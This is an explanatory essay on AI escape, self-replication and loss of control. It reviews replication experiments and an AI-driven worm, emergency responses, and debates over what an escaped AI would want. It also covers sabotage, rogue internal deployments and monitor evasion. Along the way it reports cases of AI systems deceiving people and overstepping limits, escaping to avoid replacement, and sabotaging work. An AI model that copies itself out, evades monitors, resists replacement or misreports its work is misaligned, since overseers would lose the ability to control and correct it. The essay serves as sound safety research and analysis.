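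The two studies conflict less than the rating suggests, because they tested different things. Air and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues gave an agent direct access to the target machine, and that it copied itself there in 70% of attempts. Black and colleagues tested more of what an AI would need, including obtaining resources, getting the weights out and persisting on new hardware, but as separate tasks, which they grouped into 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the families with ten tries at each task.

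That score could be alarming or reassuring. If every try has the same independent chance *p* of success, a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries requires only

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 0.067

A success rate of about 7% per try is enough for opening an email account, where failure has little consequence, but very poor for anything where one mistake alerts the police.

The rating also leaves out anything published since August 2025, when Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies. The rating depends on which direction of evidence dominates, so one more positive study of similar quality might raise it to "weakly plausible".

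In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published a test that combined hacking and copying. An agent had to break into a server, copy a model's weights and supporting software onto it, and start the model running there. The test counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The Qwen models copied themselves, but commercial models can't access their own weights, so the researchers had them install a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead.

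| Model | Success rate, refusals excluded | Success rate, refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues exclude refusals from the rates they report, which is the right choice for measuring what a model can do. Rates that include refusals are closer to what would happen if someone simply asked. The gap between the two is especially wide for GPT-5.4, which refused in more than half of its runs.

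The success rate of Anthropic's strongest line of models rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later in February 2026. Most of the gain came from better copying rather than better hacking. Opus 4.5 had already taken full control of the target server in every run in which it didn't refuse, but it usually failed to get the new copy working.

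In a further test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended it.

This is much stronger evidence that a model can copy itself than anyone had in 2025. It is weaker evidence that a model could survive outside the laboratory, because the researchers had removed most of the obstacles. They told the agent to replicate and gave it the address of its target. Each target had one easily exploited flaw, no defences, accessible login details, and the right GPUs. Air and colleagues think that finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and well enough equipped is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory,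 but they didn't test whether the agent could do this.

Simple arithmetic supports them. If every copy made one more copy each hour, there would be over 8 billion after 33 hours, which is far more than the world has suitable machines for. So copying speed can't be what limits the spread for long. Epidemiologists ask how many people each patient infects, and the same question applies here:

new copies per copy = machines attacked before removal × success rate

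The population grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 33%, each copy has to attack more than three suitable machines in that time. When Air and colleagues had copies of Qwen3.5-122B attack new targets, the rate fell to 9% at the second server and 6% at the third. At 6%, each copy would need to attack at least 17 machines. Real defences would lower the success rate, and better models would raise it.

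The rate of spread was higher on a more realistic network. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, that uses a language model to plan its attacks. The worm runs the model on the computers it has taken over, so no AI company can cut it off. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines on an isolated network in 15 week-long experiments. It also used security advisories to identify and exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended. This is some evidence of adaptation, at least to new information.

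Guan and colleagues deliberately made the network vulnerable, though with flaws common in real companies. They also didn't try to hide the worm. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, familiar measures such as patching, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen passwords still stop the worm from spreading. The experiment shows that a modest model can persist and do damage on a badly defended network, but not that it could accumulate the resources for a catastrophe.

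### Would escaped AIs be outmatched?

Even an AI that spreads widely may never become powerful. Sceptics who think replicating agents are probably not an existential threat accept much of the evidence about AIs copying themselves. Their argument is mostly economic and develops Richard Ngo's point that escaped AIs would have far less computing power than the AI laboratories.

The sceptics argue that an escaped AI would find it hardest to keep the hardware it most needs. GPUs that can run a leading model are extremely valuable, so their owners guard them. If an AI openly took over a data centre, the owner would turn off the machines and reinstall everything. The AI could stay hidden by using only a small fraction of the machines, but that would severely limit its computing power.

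Sceptics also expect defenders to have better AI. If companies use the strongest models to find and fix flaws in their systems, a weaker escaped model should have little left to exploit. Some go further and think an outbreak could make the world safer, because people would see a real rogue AI while it was still weak enough to beat, and governments would have a reason to prepare for stronger ones.

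Critics reply that better defences exist long before everybody uses them. Hospitals and public services often run old software with known flaws, and even a good defensive AI doesn't help an organisation that hasn't installed it. Attackers also have a cost advantage. Computing on stolen hardware is free for an escaped AI, while defenders pay for theirs and have to fix their systems without breaking them. Criminals might also host escaped AIs in exchange for a share of the profits. And an escaped AI doesn't have to rival the best laboratory models to do harm.

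Critics doubt that the warning would be dramatic enough. Rogue agents might become a background nuisance, like spam, that people learn to live with.

I find it useful to ask which number in the example each reply would change.

Most of them raise the chance of survival, and a few raise the chance of gaining large resources. They make a strong case that escaped AIs could do lasting and expensive damage, but they raise the chance of the last step much less.

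Sceptics accept that their argument fails if AI companies neglect their own security, or if a rule keeps the strongest models away from the people defending networks. They also accept that it doesn't cover the escape of a model that is better than everything defending against it. Such a model might take over most of the world's AI hardware before anyone could respond, and then use that hardware to stay in control. For the strongest models, the disagreement is again about how much better they would be than the defences.

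### Finding an escaped AI and shutting it down

The chance of survival also depends on how well people respond. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relies largely on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. Openly released models are harder to monitor because people can modify and run them with little oversight.

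Somani and colleagues say that ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, are essential but may not be enough. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Early detection is therefore especially valuable. They recommend that governments track computing resources, and that developers agree in advance on who will raise the alarm and practise raising it.

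Where the AI is running also matters. Redwood Research's essay points out that people can reliably, though expensively, shut down a rogue deployment inside the developer's data centre, because they know where the building is. They would have to find the copies first if the AI were running elsewhere. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency brakes, but researchers don't yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them.

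Officials might not know they were dealing with an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of those responses were incompatible. A government that guessed wrong could start a conflict with another country while the AI kept spreading. Many participants thought that current capabilities were insufficient and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. But in the scenario the agents had already spread across a great many systems, so this judgement applies to a late stage of the sequence.

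Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, starts from an even worse position. He assumes that the AI is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat, and he looks for measures that the United States could take quickly and alone. He considers three:

- **An electromagnetic pulse.** Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground. But buildings provide shielding, and nobody knows how much equipment would fail. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. Other nuclear powers might take them for a first strike, and the damage to power grids could hurt people more than it hurt the AI.
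- **Shutting down the internet.** This could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. But the internet has no single switch and many redundant connections, so a shutdown probably wouldn't be complete, and it would disrupt essential services.
- **Releasing another AI.** A specialised program could hunt down the rogue copies or compete with them for computing power. No such program has proved itself against a sophisticated AI, and people might lose control of the hunter too.

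Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, and that preventing the situation matters most. His conclusion supports the view that a globally distributed, hostile and highly capable AI would be a disaster, but it doesn't show that every escape leads to one. He deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which he thinks are probably critical to any strategy. Those measures are most likely to work soon after an escape, when there are few copies and someone may still know where they are.

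### A scenario with a million rogue AIs

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes a scenario with many rogue AIs, whereas most stories about escape follow a single AI that breaks out and wins. The scenario branches off from *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, and gives approximate numbers of rogue AIs at each stage.

In Ånestrand's version, the first wave starts in mid-2026, after a developer openly releases a model that can replicate. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others send it out on purpose with money and instructions. By November there are about 100,000 rogue AIs. About 70% of them are trying to earn money, 20% are waging cyberwarfare for governments, 3% are trying to cause destruction and 7% have other goals. Many of the money-makers still send their profits to the people who launched them. Ånestrand counts these AIs as rogue, even though they are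 following instructions, because nobody can control them any longer.

Governments can't remove all the escaped AIs without shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much. They go after the most harmful ones first, which is partly why the destructive group stays small. The rogue AIs attack power grids and water treatment plants, but most attacks fail. They can adjust their own training and tools, but they lack the computing power to catch up with the laboratories. So at this stage there are 100,000 escaped AIs and a great deal of crime and disruption, but no catastrophe.

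The scenario gets worse as more capable models get out. In early 2027, China steals a leading model called Agent-2, which later leaks to criminals and terrorists, and the number of rogue AIs rises to about a million. A pandemic breaks out in August 2027. The cause may be terrorists who used Agent-2 to develop a weapon, or unrelated careless research. In October, a much stronger model called Agent-4 learns that its developer is about to replace it, and escapes. It spreads and starts work on a successor, Agent-5. The United States and China respond by building a superintelligence. Agent-5 has fewer resources than this opponent and settles for territory in space.

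The scenario is fiction, and its details are guesses. Its first wave was due by mid-2026, when Air et al. and Guan et al. were still demonstrating replication on machines they had set up. The peaceful ending also requires two rival governments to build a safe superintelligence within months, which is a lot to assume. But the order of events is coherent. The pandemic happens two months before the most dangerous AI escapes, and that escape ends in a treaty.

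## How much does the outcome depend on what the AI wants after it leaves?

An escaped AI that could cause a catastrophe won't necessarily try to. To isolate the effect of an AI's aims, suppose it has left its developer's hardware, nobody can stop it, and it can do most of what it sets out to do. It might want so little that hardly anyone notices it. It might trade with people and obey their laws. It might take power and either leave people alive or kill everyone. Some writers describe outcomes they consider worse than human extinction.

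Here, an AI "wants" an outcome if its actions reliably steer towards it, whether or not the AI has feelings. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has no passion for winning, but it contests every pawn because it steers games towards positions where it wins.

### An AI that wants very little

In the 2024 MIRI essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an AI built by OpenAI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. The AI has crossed the outermost boundary and nobody controls it, but its escape does almost no harm.

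Yudkowsky does not find this reassuring, because OpenAI would call that AI a failure and build another. Companies make more money from AIs that can solve hard problems, and he argues that training on hard problems makes AIs persistent. His example is a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. The program had failed to start, so the model searched the network, found a misconfigured tool that controlled the test machines, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text.

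This shows that a model can be very persistent at a task its testers have set, but not that it wanted anything more once it had the answer, so it is weak evidence about what an AI would do after escaping. Yudkowsky's point about companies is stronger. If they keep building new AIs until one is ambitious enough to be profitable, a few harmless departures are little evidence about the next one. He adds that even a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy, since that could be the easiest way to get what it wants.

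### An AI with something to gain from peace

An AI with larger ambitions may still do better by trading than by fighting. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law pushes it toward fighting by treating it as its developer's property. If the AI's goals overlap with the developer's by only 40%, the developer would much prefer a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the developer will turn the AI off or retrain it. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. Its resistance then gives people a stronger reason to destroy it.

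Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off at peace. Here is a version with invented payoffs, with the people's payoff first in each pair:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI doesn't attack, people get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by fighting back and 0 by doing nothing. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1.

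Threatening to punish the AI adds little deterrence, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would be enough. People couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring it as AIs became more capable, and such a right benefits the AI only by making people worse off. A contract in which both sides promise not to destroy each other wouldn't work either, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue.

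They propose instead that AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. People might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure, for example, and either side could enforce the deal. Each deal would be small, but there could be billions of them, and a war would end all future trade.

In the invented game, let *T* be what each side expects to gain from trade if both keep the peace. Mutual peace is now worth 3 + *T* to each. Attacking a peaceful opponent is still worth only 4, so it stops being worthwhile once *T* is more than 1. But if the other side is going to attack, fighting back is still better than doing nothing, so fear can still start a war. Suppose one side thinks there is a probability *p* that the other will keep the peace. Then

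value of peace = *p*(3 + *T*)

value of attacking = 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

Peace is the better choice if *p* is greater than 1/*T*. A side needs to be more than 10% confident that the other is peaceful if trade is worth 10, and more than 50% confident if trade is worth 2.

The proposal therefore works best if trade is very valuable and both sides expect it to last. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights are "not a panacea". The rights could also help an AI that was planning to fight later, because it could openly earn money and rent the hardware that an escaped AI would otherwise have to steal or obtain by fraud.

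*Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests going further and giving misaligned AIs the autonomy they ask for, with the aim of eventually granting them many of the rights adult humans have. The post contrasts this with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris's work on stopping such AIs from gaining dangerous autonomy. Under this proposal, some AIs would leave their developers' control with permission. If the proposal is right, confinement creates part of the danger it is supposed to prevent, which is close to the opposite of the ceiling view. But the offer would be very hard to withdraw if it proved to be a mistake.

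An AI also has a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on the law. AI Impacts argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone in a society like ours would probably doom itself too, because power stations and chip factories need human workers. This dependence protects people only until machines can do those jobs.

### When trade stops protecting people

Salib and Goldstein think people will have something to sell for longer than many expect, partly because of comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

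Yudkowsky gives an example in which two countries both gain from trade, although one is faster at making everything. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

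But the calculation assumes that Sylvania will go on existing. MIRI's essay points out that comparative advantage didn't save horses from the glue factory once there were cars, because a horse's work wasn't always worth the hay it ate. Likewise, Europeans who arrived in the Americas could gain more by taking the land than by trading with the people who lived on it. An AI that cared only about its own goals would keep the peace if

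gain from trade + cost of fighting > value of the land and energy people use

For an AI that is only somewhat more capable than people, the left side could easily be larger, since people could do it a lot of damage. Salib and Goldstein's argument covers such AIs, because their model requires an AI to be only moderately powerful. For a superintelligence, both terms on the left could shrink towards zero. Much of the apparent conflict between Salib and Goldstein's argument and Yudkowsky's arises because they have different AIs in mind, although Salib and Goldstein expect trade to remain worthwhile well after AIs have overtaken us.

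### Would a superintelligence spare Earth anyway?

Some people who want faster AI development say that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of energy elsewhere. Yudkowsky's 2024 essay is a reply to them. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with area π*r*², where *r* is Earth's radius. By the time sunlight gets here, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*², where *d* is the distance to the Sun. Earth's share is therefore

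*r*² / 4*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Yudkowsky says Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford to. Similarly, an AI collecting all the Sun's light would do slightly worse by leaving a gap for Earth, so it would need some reason to leave one.

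*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies this to people's own needs in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* A person runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is a tiny amount for an AI that could harvest stars, but the AI would provide it only if it valued the result more than anything else it could do with the power. The AI would also start out on Earth, where it could boil the oceans to cool its computers, and sparing the planet would slow it down.

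Yudkowsky deliberately draws a narrow conclusion, that abundant resources won't protect people from an AI that doesn't care about them at all. Readers debating *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity, and that people would only be asking to keep something they already have. One noted that the essay doesn't answer Paul Christiano's argument that superintelligences might care about us a little. Another replied that caring a little may not be enough, because an AI that would pay $1 to keep you alive won't pay for the artificial habitat you'd need if it took the planet apart.

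In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt makes the fullest case that a little care could be enough to keep people alive. He agrees that an AI with effectively all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thinks that keeping them alive would probably delay that growth by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use. A billionth of the roughly $100 trillion humanity produces each year is $100,000, and people spend far more than that on wildlife they will never see.

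An AI might pick up a slight preference for human survival in training, Greenblatt says, or expect somebody else, such as aliens it meets later, to reward it for keeping us alive. He puts the chance of some such motive at about 85%. He sees about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI is in a hurry, several AIs are racing each other, or it simply never gets round to it. So the chance that a small motive exists and is enough is

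0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

or about 70%. One reader who shared many of his intuitions put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Replacing 85% with 12.5% cuts the result to 10%. Nobody has measured either number, and Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort".

Small motives also wouldn't prevent deaths during the takeover itself. Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs might kill a larger share of the population, because they would find it harder to win otherwise. Adding up all the causes, he guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction. John Clark Levin expects more extreme results, either relatively few deaths or extinction. He thinks people would fight back rather than let an industrial boom passively kill them.

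Yudkowsky and his critics agree that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources. They disagree about whether an AI would care about people at all, and whether that care would keep them alive and well. It also matters whether one AI would be in charge or several would be competing. An AI with no rivals can wait a month without falling behind, but an AI in a race could lose its lead.

### Survival without power

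*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes an outcome between peaceful trade and extinction, in which AIs take control of the future and people survive on a small share of its resources. This requires the AIs to care enough to prevent human extinction when doing so takes almost none of their resources. The post suggests that training on human writing might instil that much care, much as most of us wouldn't want an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out.

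Many philosophers would still call this outcome an *existential catastrophe*. Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002 to describe threats that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides existential catastrophes into extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form.

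In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave examples of the two outcomes that people survive. In one, a disaster ruins the environment so badly that our descendants remain foragers forever. In the other, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and enslaves everyone. People could bring about the second outcome without an AI acting on its own.

How bad disempowerment is compared with extinction depends on whether we count deaths or lost potential. Suppose AIs leave people a billionth of the resources they could otherwise have used, and everybody lives a long and comfortable life. This is far better than extinction if we count deaths, because 8 billion people are still alive. But if we count lost potential and assume it is proportional to resources, humanity has lost 99.9999999% of its future, which is almost as bad as losing all of it.

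How bad the outcome would be also depends on whose potential matters. An AI civilisation might count as intelligent life originating on Earth. If its members had good lives, some people would think less had been lost, even if humans had died out. Others would still see the outcome as a total loss.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says they could come from cruel or vengeful agents with powerful technology, or from AIs that create suffering on purpose. They could also come from neglect, if a future civilisation tolerated vast suffering much as people tolerate the suffering of wild animals. The guide recommends research on preventing destructive conflicts involving AIs. Threats are one danger in such conflicts. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might threaten to harm people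 to pressure somebody who cares about them.

One surprising s-risk arises when people almost succeed in giving an AI their values, which Brian Tomasik calls a "near miss" on his website, Reducing Suffering. An AI that cares only about making paperclips has no particular reason to create minds, but one that has learned most of what people value might create huge numbers of minds similar to ours. If it gets one important detail wrong, all of those minds could suffer.

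Tomasik's extreme example is an AI with a perfect mathematical description of human values, *V*, and instructions to maximise it. An error reverses the sign, so the AI maximises −*V* and deliberately produces whatever people most want to avoid. With this error, a more accurate description of human values leads to a worse result. He hopes this example is unrealistic, since developers could add checks. In a milder example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but it misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe depression or anxiety.

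Tomasik points out that people make mistakes of this kind too. In 2016, hackers sent John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, an email about his Gmail account. An aide asked the IT staff whether it was genuine. The staff member who replied meant to call it "illegitimate" but wrote "legitimate", which did more harm than gibberish would have because it let the hackers in.

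The risk of a near miss is close to zero if nobody tries to align an AI with human values, and zero if people succeed completely. It is highest somewhere in between, so better alignment could first increase the risk and then reduce it. Tomasik also gives a rough calculation for anyone whose main aim is to reduce suffering. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI with the goal of preventing suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, while an AI with the reverse goal would create nearly all the suffering that is possible. On those assumptions, giving an AI the goal of preventing suffering does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million.

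The calculation depends heavily on an invented figure, and Tomasik doesn't claim to know whether near misses are worse overall than complete failures. A complete failure could still lead to astronomical suffering, since an AI with no human values might create suffering minds because they were useful for some computation. A near-miss AI might at least avoid causing the worst agony.

We can rank any of these outcomes below extinction only if we think enough suffering can make a future worse than an empty one. Tomasik notes that for someone who counted only happiness, the worst the reversed-sign AI could do is create a universe without any. Many of the scenarios also depend on the assumptions that simulated minds can suffer, that their suffering matters morally, and that it should be added up across enormous numbers of minds. Someone who rejects these assumptions can still think an AI could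 do worse things to living people than kill them.

An AI that cares about people a little has a reason to keep them alive, but it may not treat them as they would choose. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website says that if an AI's preferences did involve humans, that "probably wouldn't turn out well for us".

### Ranking a departure

An AI's escape can therefore lead to almost nothing, to extinction or to something worse. This undermines the claim that escape is the worst case, as usually stated, because "escape" covers all of these outcomes. The escape of the AI in the woods, for example, is not worse than a nuclear war. Someone could defend the claim by comparing only the worst possible escape with everything else, but the claim would then have to specify what the AI wants.

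What we can compare is expected harm, which is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up. Suppose one escape in 100 led to an AI takeover, the other 99 killed nobody, and Greenblatt is right that a takeover would kill half of all people in expectation. The expected number of deaths from an escape would then be

0.01 × 0.5 × 8 billion = 40 million

A war that was certain to kill 10 million people would be worse than 99 of every 100 escapes, but the expected death toll of an escape would be four times as high, at 40 million. If only one escape in 1,000 led to a takeover, that expected toll would fall to 4 million. The war would then have the higher expected toll and would still be worse than almost all escapes.

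A company or government can use this kind of comparison to decide how much to spend on preventing escapes, if it specifies which AI it means. Outcomes worse than extinction make the comparison much harder. Someone who thinks astronomical suffering is a million times worse than extinction will find that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the other outcomes, so people who agree on every probability could still rank an escape very differently.

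## Can an AI do catastrophic harm before it leaves, or without leaving?

An AI inside its developer's data centre already has much of what an escaped AI would have to earn or steal. It runs on excellent hardware that somebody else pays for, and the developer's staff give it access to their code and ask for its advice. An AI with bad aims might therefore do better to stay, at least for a while. "Leaving" here means getting off the developer's hardware, because the case for treating escape as special is strongest at that boundary.

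### Three orders of events

An AI may do harm in order to leave, such as by lying to its operators, stealing passwords, or breaking into a machine that blocks its way out. Because this harm is a by-product of trying to leave, it is usually no larger than leaving requires. It could still be serious if the AI tries to leave through somebody else's systems, such as a hospital's network.

An AI may also finish doing the harm before it leaves, so that leaving only prevents people from correcting it. Suppose an AI spends six months planting flaws in a power company's software and then copies itself to an outside server. The company was already in danger before the AI left, but now nobody can switch off a system that knows where all the flaws are. The developer can still question the original model, but has little reason to trust its answers.

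An AI may also do harm without ever leaving. It might give bad advice for years, or run unmonitored on its developer's machines, and monitoring for escape would detect neither.

These cases differ in what would have changed if the AI had been unable to get out. An AI that stole passwords only to escape would have gained nothing from the theft. The power company's software would still have had the same flaws, but people would have had a better chance of repairing them. If the AI never tries to leave, a stronger barrier makes no difference. The limit claim is false if an AI can do catastrophic harm before it leaves or without leaving.

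### Sabotage without an escape

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 covers cases where an AI with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. The report includes innocent mistakes in very high-stakes situations, so the AI doesn't have to be hostile. The report doesn't cover cases caused mainly by a person's harmful intentions.

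The most direct route to such harm is through safety research. Developers use their current AI to help find out whether the next one is dangerous. If the current AI does this work badly, or tampers with an important experiment, a dangerous successor may look safe, and the developer may give it more freedom than it should have.

An AI could also leave weaknesses in the company's software for a later model to exploit, or corrupt the data that later models learn from. The AI may gain nothing from this itself, so it would need a goal that depends on what later models do.

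An AI could do catastrophic harm outside the AI companies by giving biased advice. Anthropic thinks that major governments account for most of the remaining sabotage risk, after AI developers. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI that puts carefully chosen errors into its intelligence analyses for the CIA, which then recommends a foolish war. People would fight that war with ordinary weapons, and the AI would never have to leave its server.

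Anthropic lists eight routes in all. For each, it estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex the task would be. It also judges how much reassurance to take from monitoring and from the model's apparent lack of motive.

| Route | Frequency | Complexity | Reassurance from lack of motive | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
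| Sabotaging selected safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting flaws in code for later models | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting later models' training data | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying itself out and running independently | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running unmonitored inside the company | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
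| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Skewing decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Weak |

Only one of the eight requires the model to leave its developer's hardware, and Anthropic considers that one less dangerous than most of the others. Even if Opus 4.6 escaped, found hardware and kept itself running, Anthropic thinks the model would have relatively little potential to turn this into catastrophic or irreversible harm.

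The list alone doesn't refute the limit claim. In its April 2026 assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that these routes are not harmful outcomes in themselves but create the conditions for something worse. In safety engineering terms, sabotage is a hazard, just as escape is. In some scenarios, a corrupted successor would still have to escape before it could do anything catastrophic. The limit claim then holds, but only technically, because the decisive event happened inside the data centre one model earlier. No escape is needed for the foolish war, or for a catastrophe caused by a successor that people trust enough to put in charge of something important.

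Some evidence suggests that models will sabotage work. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models covertly changed code, and others in which models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. But a model that misbehaves in a simulation may not do so in a real workplace. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, put little weight on demonstrations of this kind when it assessed AI companies in 2026.

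### A rogue deployment inside the company

Redwood Research's Buck Shlegeris thinks a rogue deployment inside the developer's data centre may be a bigger problem than one outside. He is fairly optimistic about stopping a model from copying itself out, because its weights are a very large file and a developer can limit how much data leaves the data centre. That limit doesn't stop a rogue copy from running inside the data centre, where the weights already are.

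An internal deployment could also have far more computing power than an escaped AI. Suppose a company has a million high-end GPUs and a rogue deployment takes over 10,000 of them (1%). In the Palisade Research replication tests, a pair of such GPUs cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, so an escaped AI would have to pay $600,000 to $960,000 a day for the same hardware. Shlegeris describes rogue deployments ranging from a few GPUs for an hour to most of a data centre, and warns that a small one could use its short time to look for a way to set up a longer one.

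The AI could also interfere with the developer's most important work, including safety research and the training of the next model. An escaped copy would have to break back in to do this. Anthropic thinks that if an AI launched a lasting internal deployment even once, the consequences could be serious. By contrast, it says the benefit of catching Claude trying to copy itself out arguably outweighs the damage if Claude succeeded.

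That comparison depends on how capable the model is. Anthropic expected an escaped Opus 4.6 to have trouble paying its bills, but a stronger model might not. Anthropic also points out that criminals could steal an escaped copy more easily, even if the AI itself achieved nothing.

An internal deployment is easier to end than an external one because people know where it is running. But they have to know that there is something to shut down, and shutting down the data centre would also stop the company's products and research. Computing power is scarce inside an AI company, so people may notice if some goes missing. Anthropic says that many of its staff do work that could lead them to notice this, although it considers this only weak reassurance.

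Someone who holds the ceiling view could call an internal rogue deployment an escape, since the AI has got away from its developer's safety measures. An AI could then escape without leaving the machines it started on, and security that only stops it from leaving wouldn't prevent this. This definition also doesn't cover an AI that does its assigned work badly while every safety measure is running.

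### METR's assessment of four AI companies

The best outside evidence on rogue deployments comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

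METR studied companies rather than individual model releases, which makes sense because a company's own staff usually use a model before the public does. Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before making Mythos Preview more widely available to its staff as an agent. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use. A check just before public release would come too late to prevent a rogue deployment inside the company.

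METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Shlegeris's definition is a little broader and also covers a model that an employee knowingly runs without safeguards. METR asked whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth, and predicting what an opponent would do.

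METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. So the most likely motive was to get a task done, or appear to. Similarly, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview might start a rogue deployment just to get round a permission or a usage limit.

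On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. The most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that they would find it very difficult to fool the monitors. That conclusion would no longer hold if companies built models that could do the same reasoning without writing it down.

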